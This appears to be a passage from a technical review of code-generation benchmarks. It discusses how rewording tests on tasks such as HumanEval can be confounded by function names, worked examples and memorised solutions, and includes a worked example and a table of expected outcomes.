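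At the end of the search, all four rule sets included an instruction to replace a required function name with a neutral one, except where an online judge needs the original. A specific name can suggest the wrong program as easily as the right one, and removing it makes the model rely more on the description. However, this rule may have been one of the six handwritten ones, and because the rules were not tested separately, it is unclear how many successes came from it.

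### Other ways to pass a rewording test

A model can still solve a reworded task without understanding the new sentence, by using the function's name and the worked examples or by recalling a solution from its training data.

Memorisation is a bigger concern for newer models than it was for Codex. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so later training data may include its handwritten tasks and their solutions. If a model recognises the `truncate_number` task, swapping synonyms in the docstring is a weak test of robustness.

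Recalling solutions from memory would make a model look more robust to rewording than it is. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, 40 from memory and 40 by reading the description. Rewording then makes it fail only ten tasks, all among the 40 it solved by reading. The measured drop is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, but the drop on the tasks it solved by reading is 25%. A newer model could therefore show a smaller drop than an older one only because it has memorised more of the benchmark.

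LiveCodeBench reduces this problem by adding new contest problems over time, but that only helps with problems published after a model's training data was collected. Akli and colleagues drew their test tasks from the full set of 1,055 and balanced them by source website, not by date. They attribute their successes to the rules removing ambiguity that keeps a model from "recognizing a task it already knows how to solve". This could mean recognising a general type of problem, or a particular problem and its published solution.

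Changing the task itself can help separate these explanations. Paul and colleagues give an example from the 2023 study of programming problems, in which "ascending order" becomes "descending order". None of the four 2026 studies measures how often newer models still solve the original problem after such a change. The next table shows what different models should do if each relied on only one source of information.

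| Change to the prompt | Relies on the description | Relies on the name and examples | Recalls a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable synonyms only | Solves the task | Solves the task | Solves the task |
| Same task, with a neutral name and no examples | Solves the task | Fails | Solves the task if it still recognises it |
| New requirement, with matching examples and a neutral name | Solves the new task | Solves it if the examples are clear enough | Writes the old program |

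A synonym test alone can't distinguish the three, because all of them pass it. The second row would expose a model that depends on the name and examples, and the third would expose one that recalls a solution. Real models probably mix all three, so the useful result would be the share of tasks that fit each pattern. The changed tasks need their own unit tests, because a program that returns a list in ascending order should now fail.
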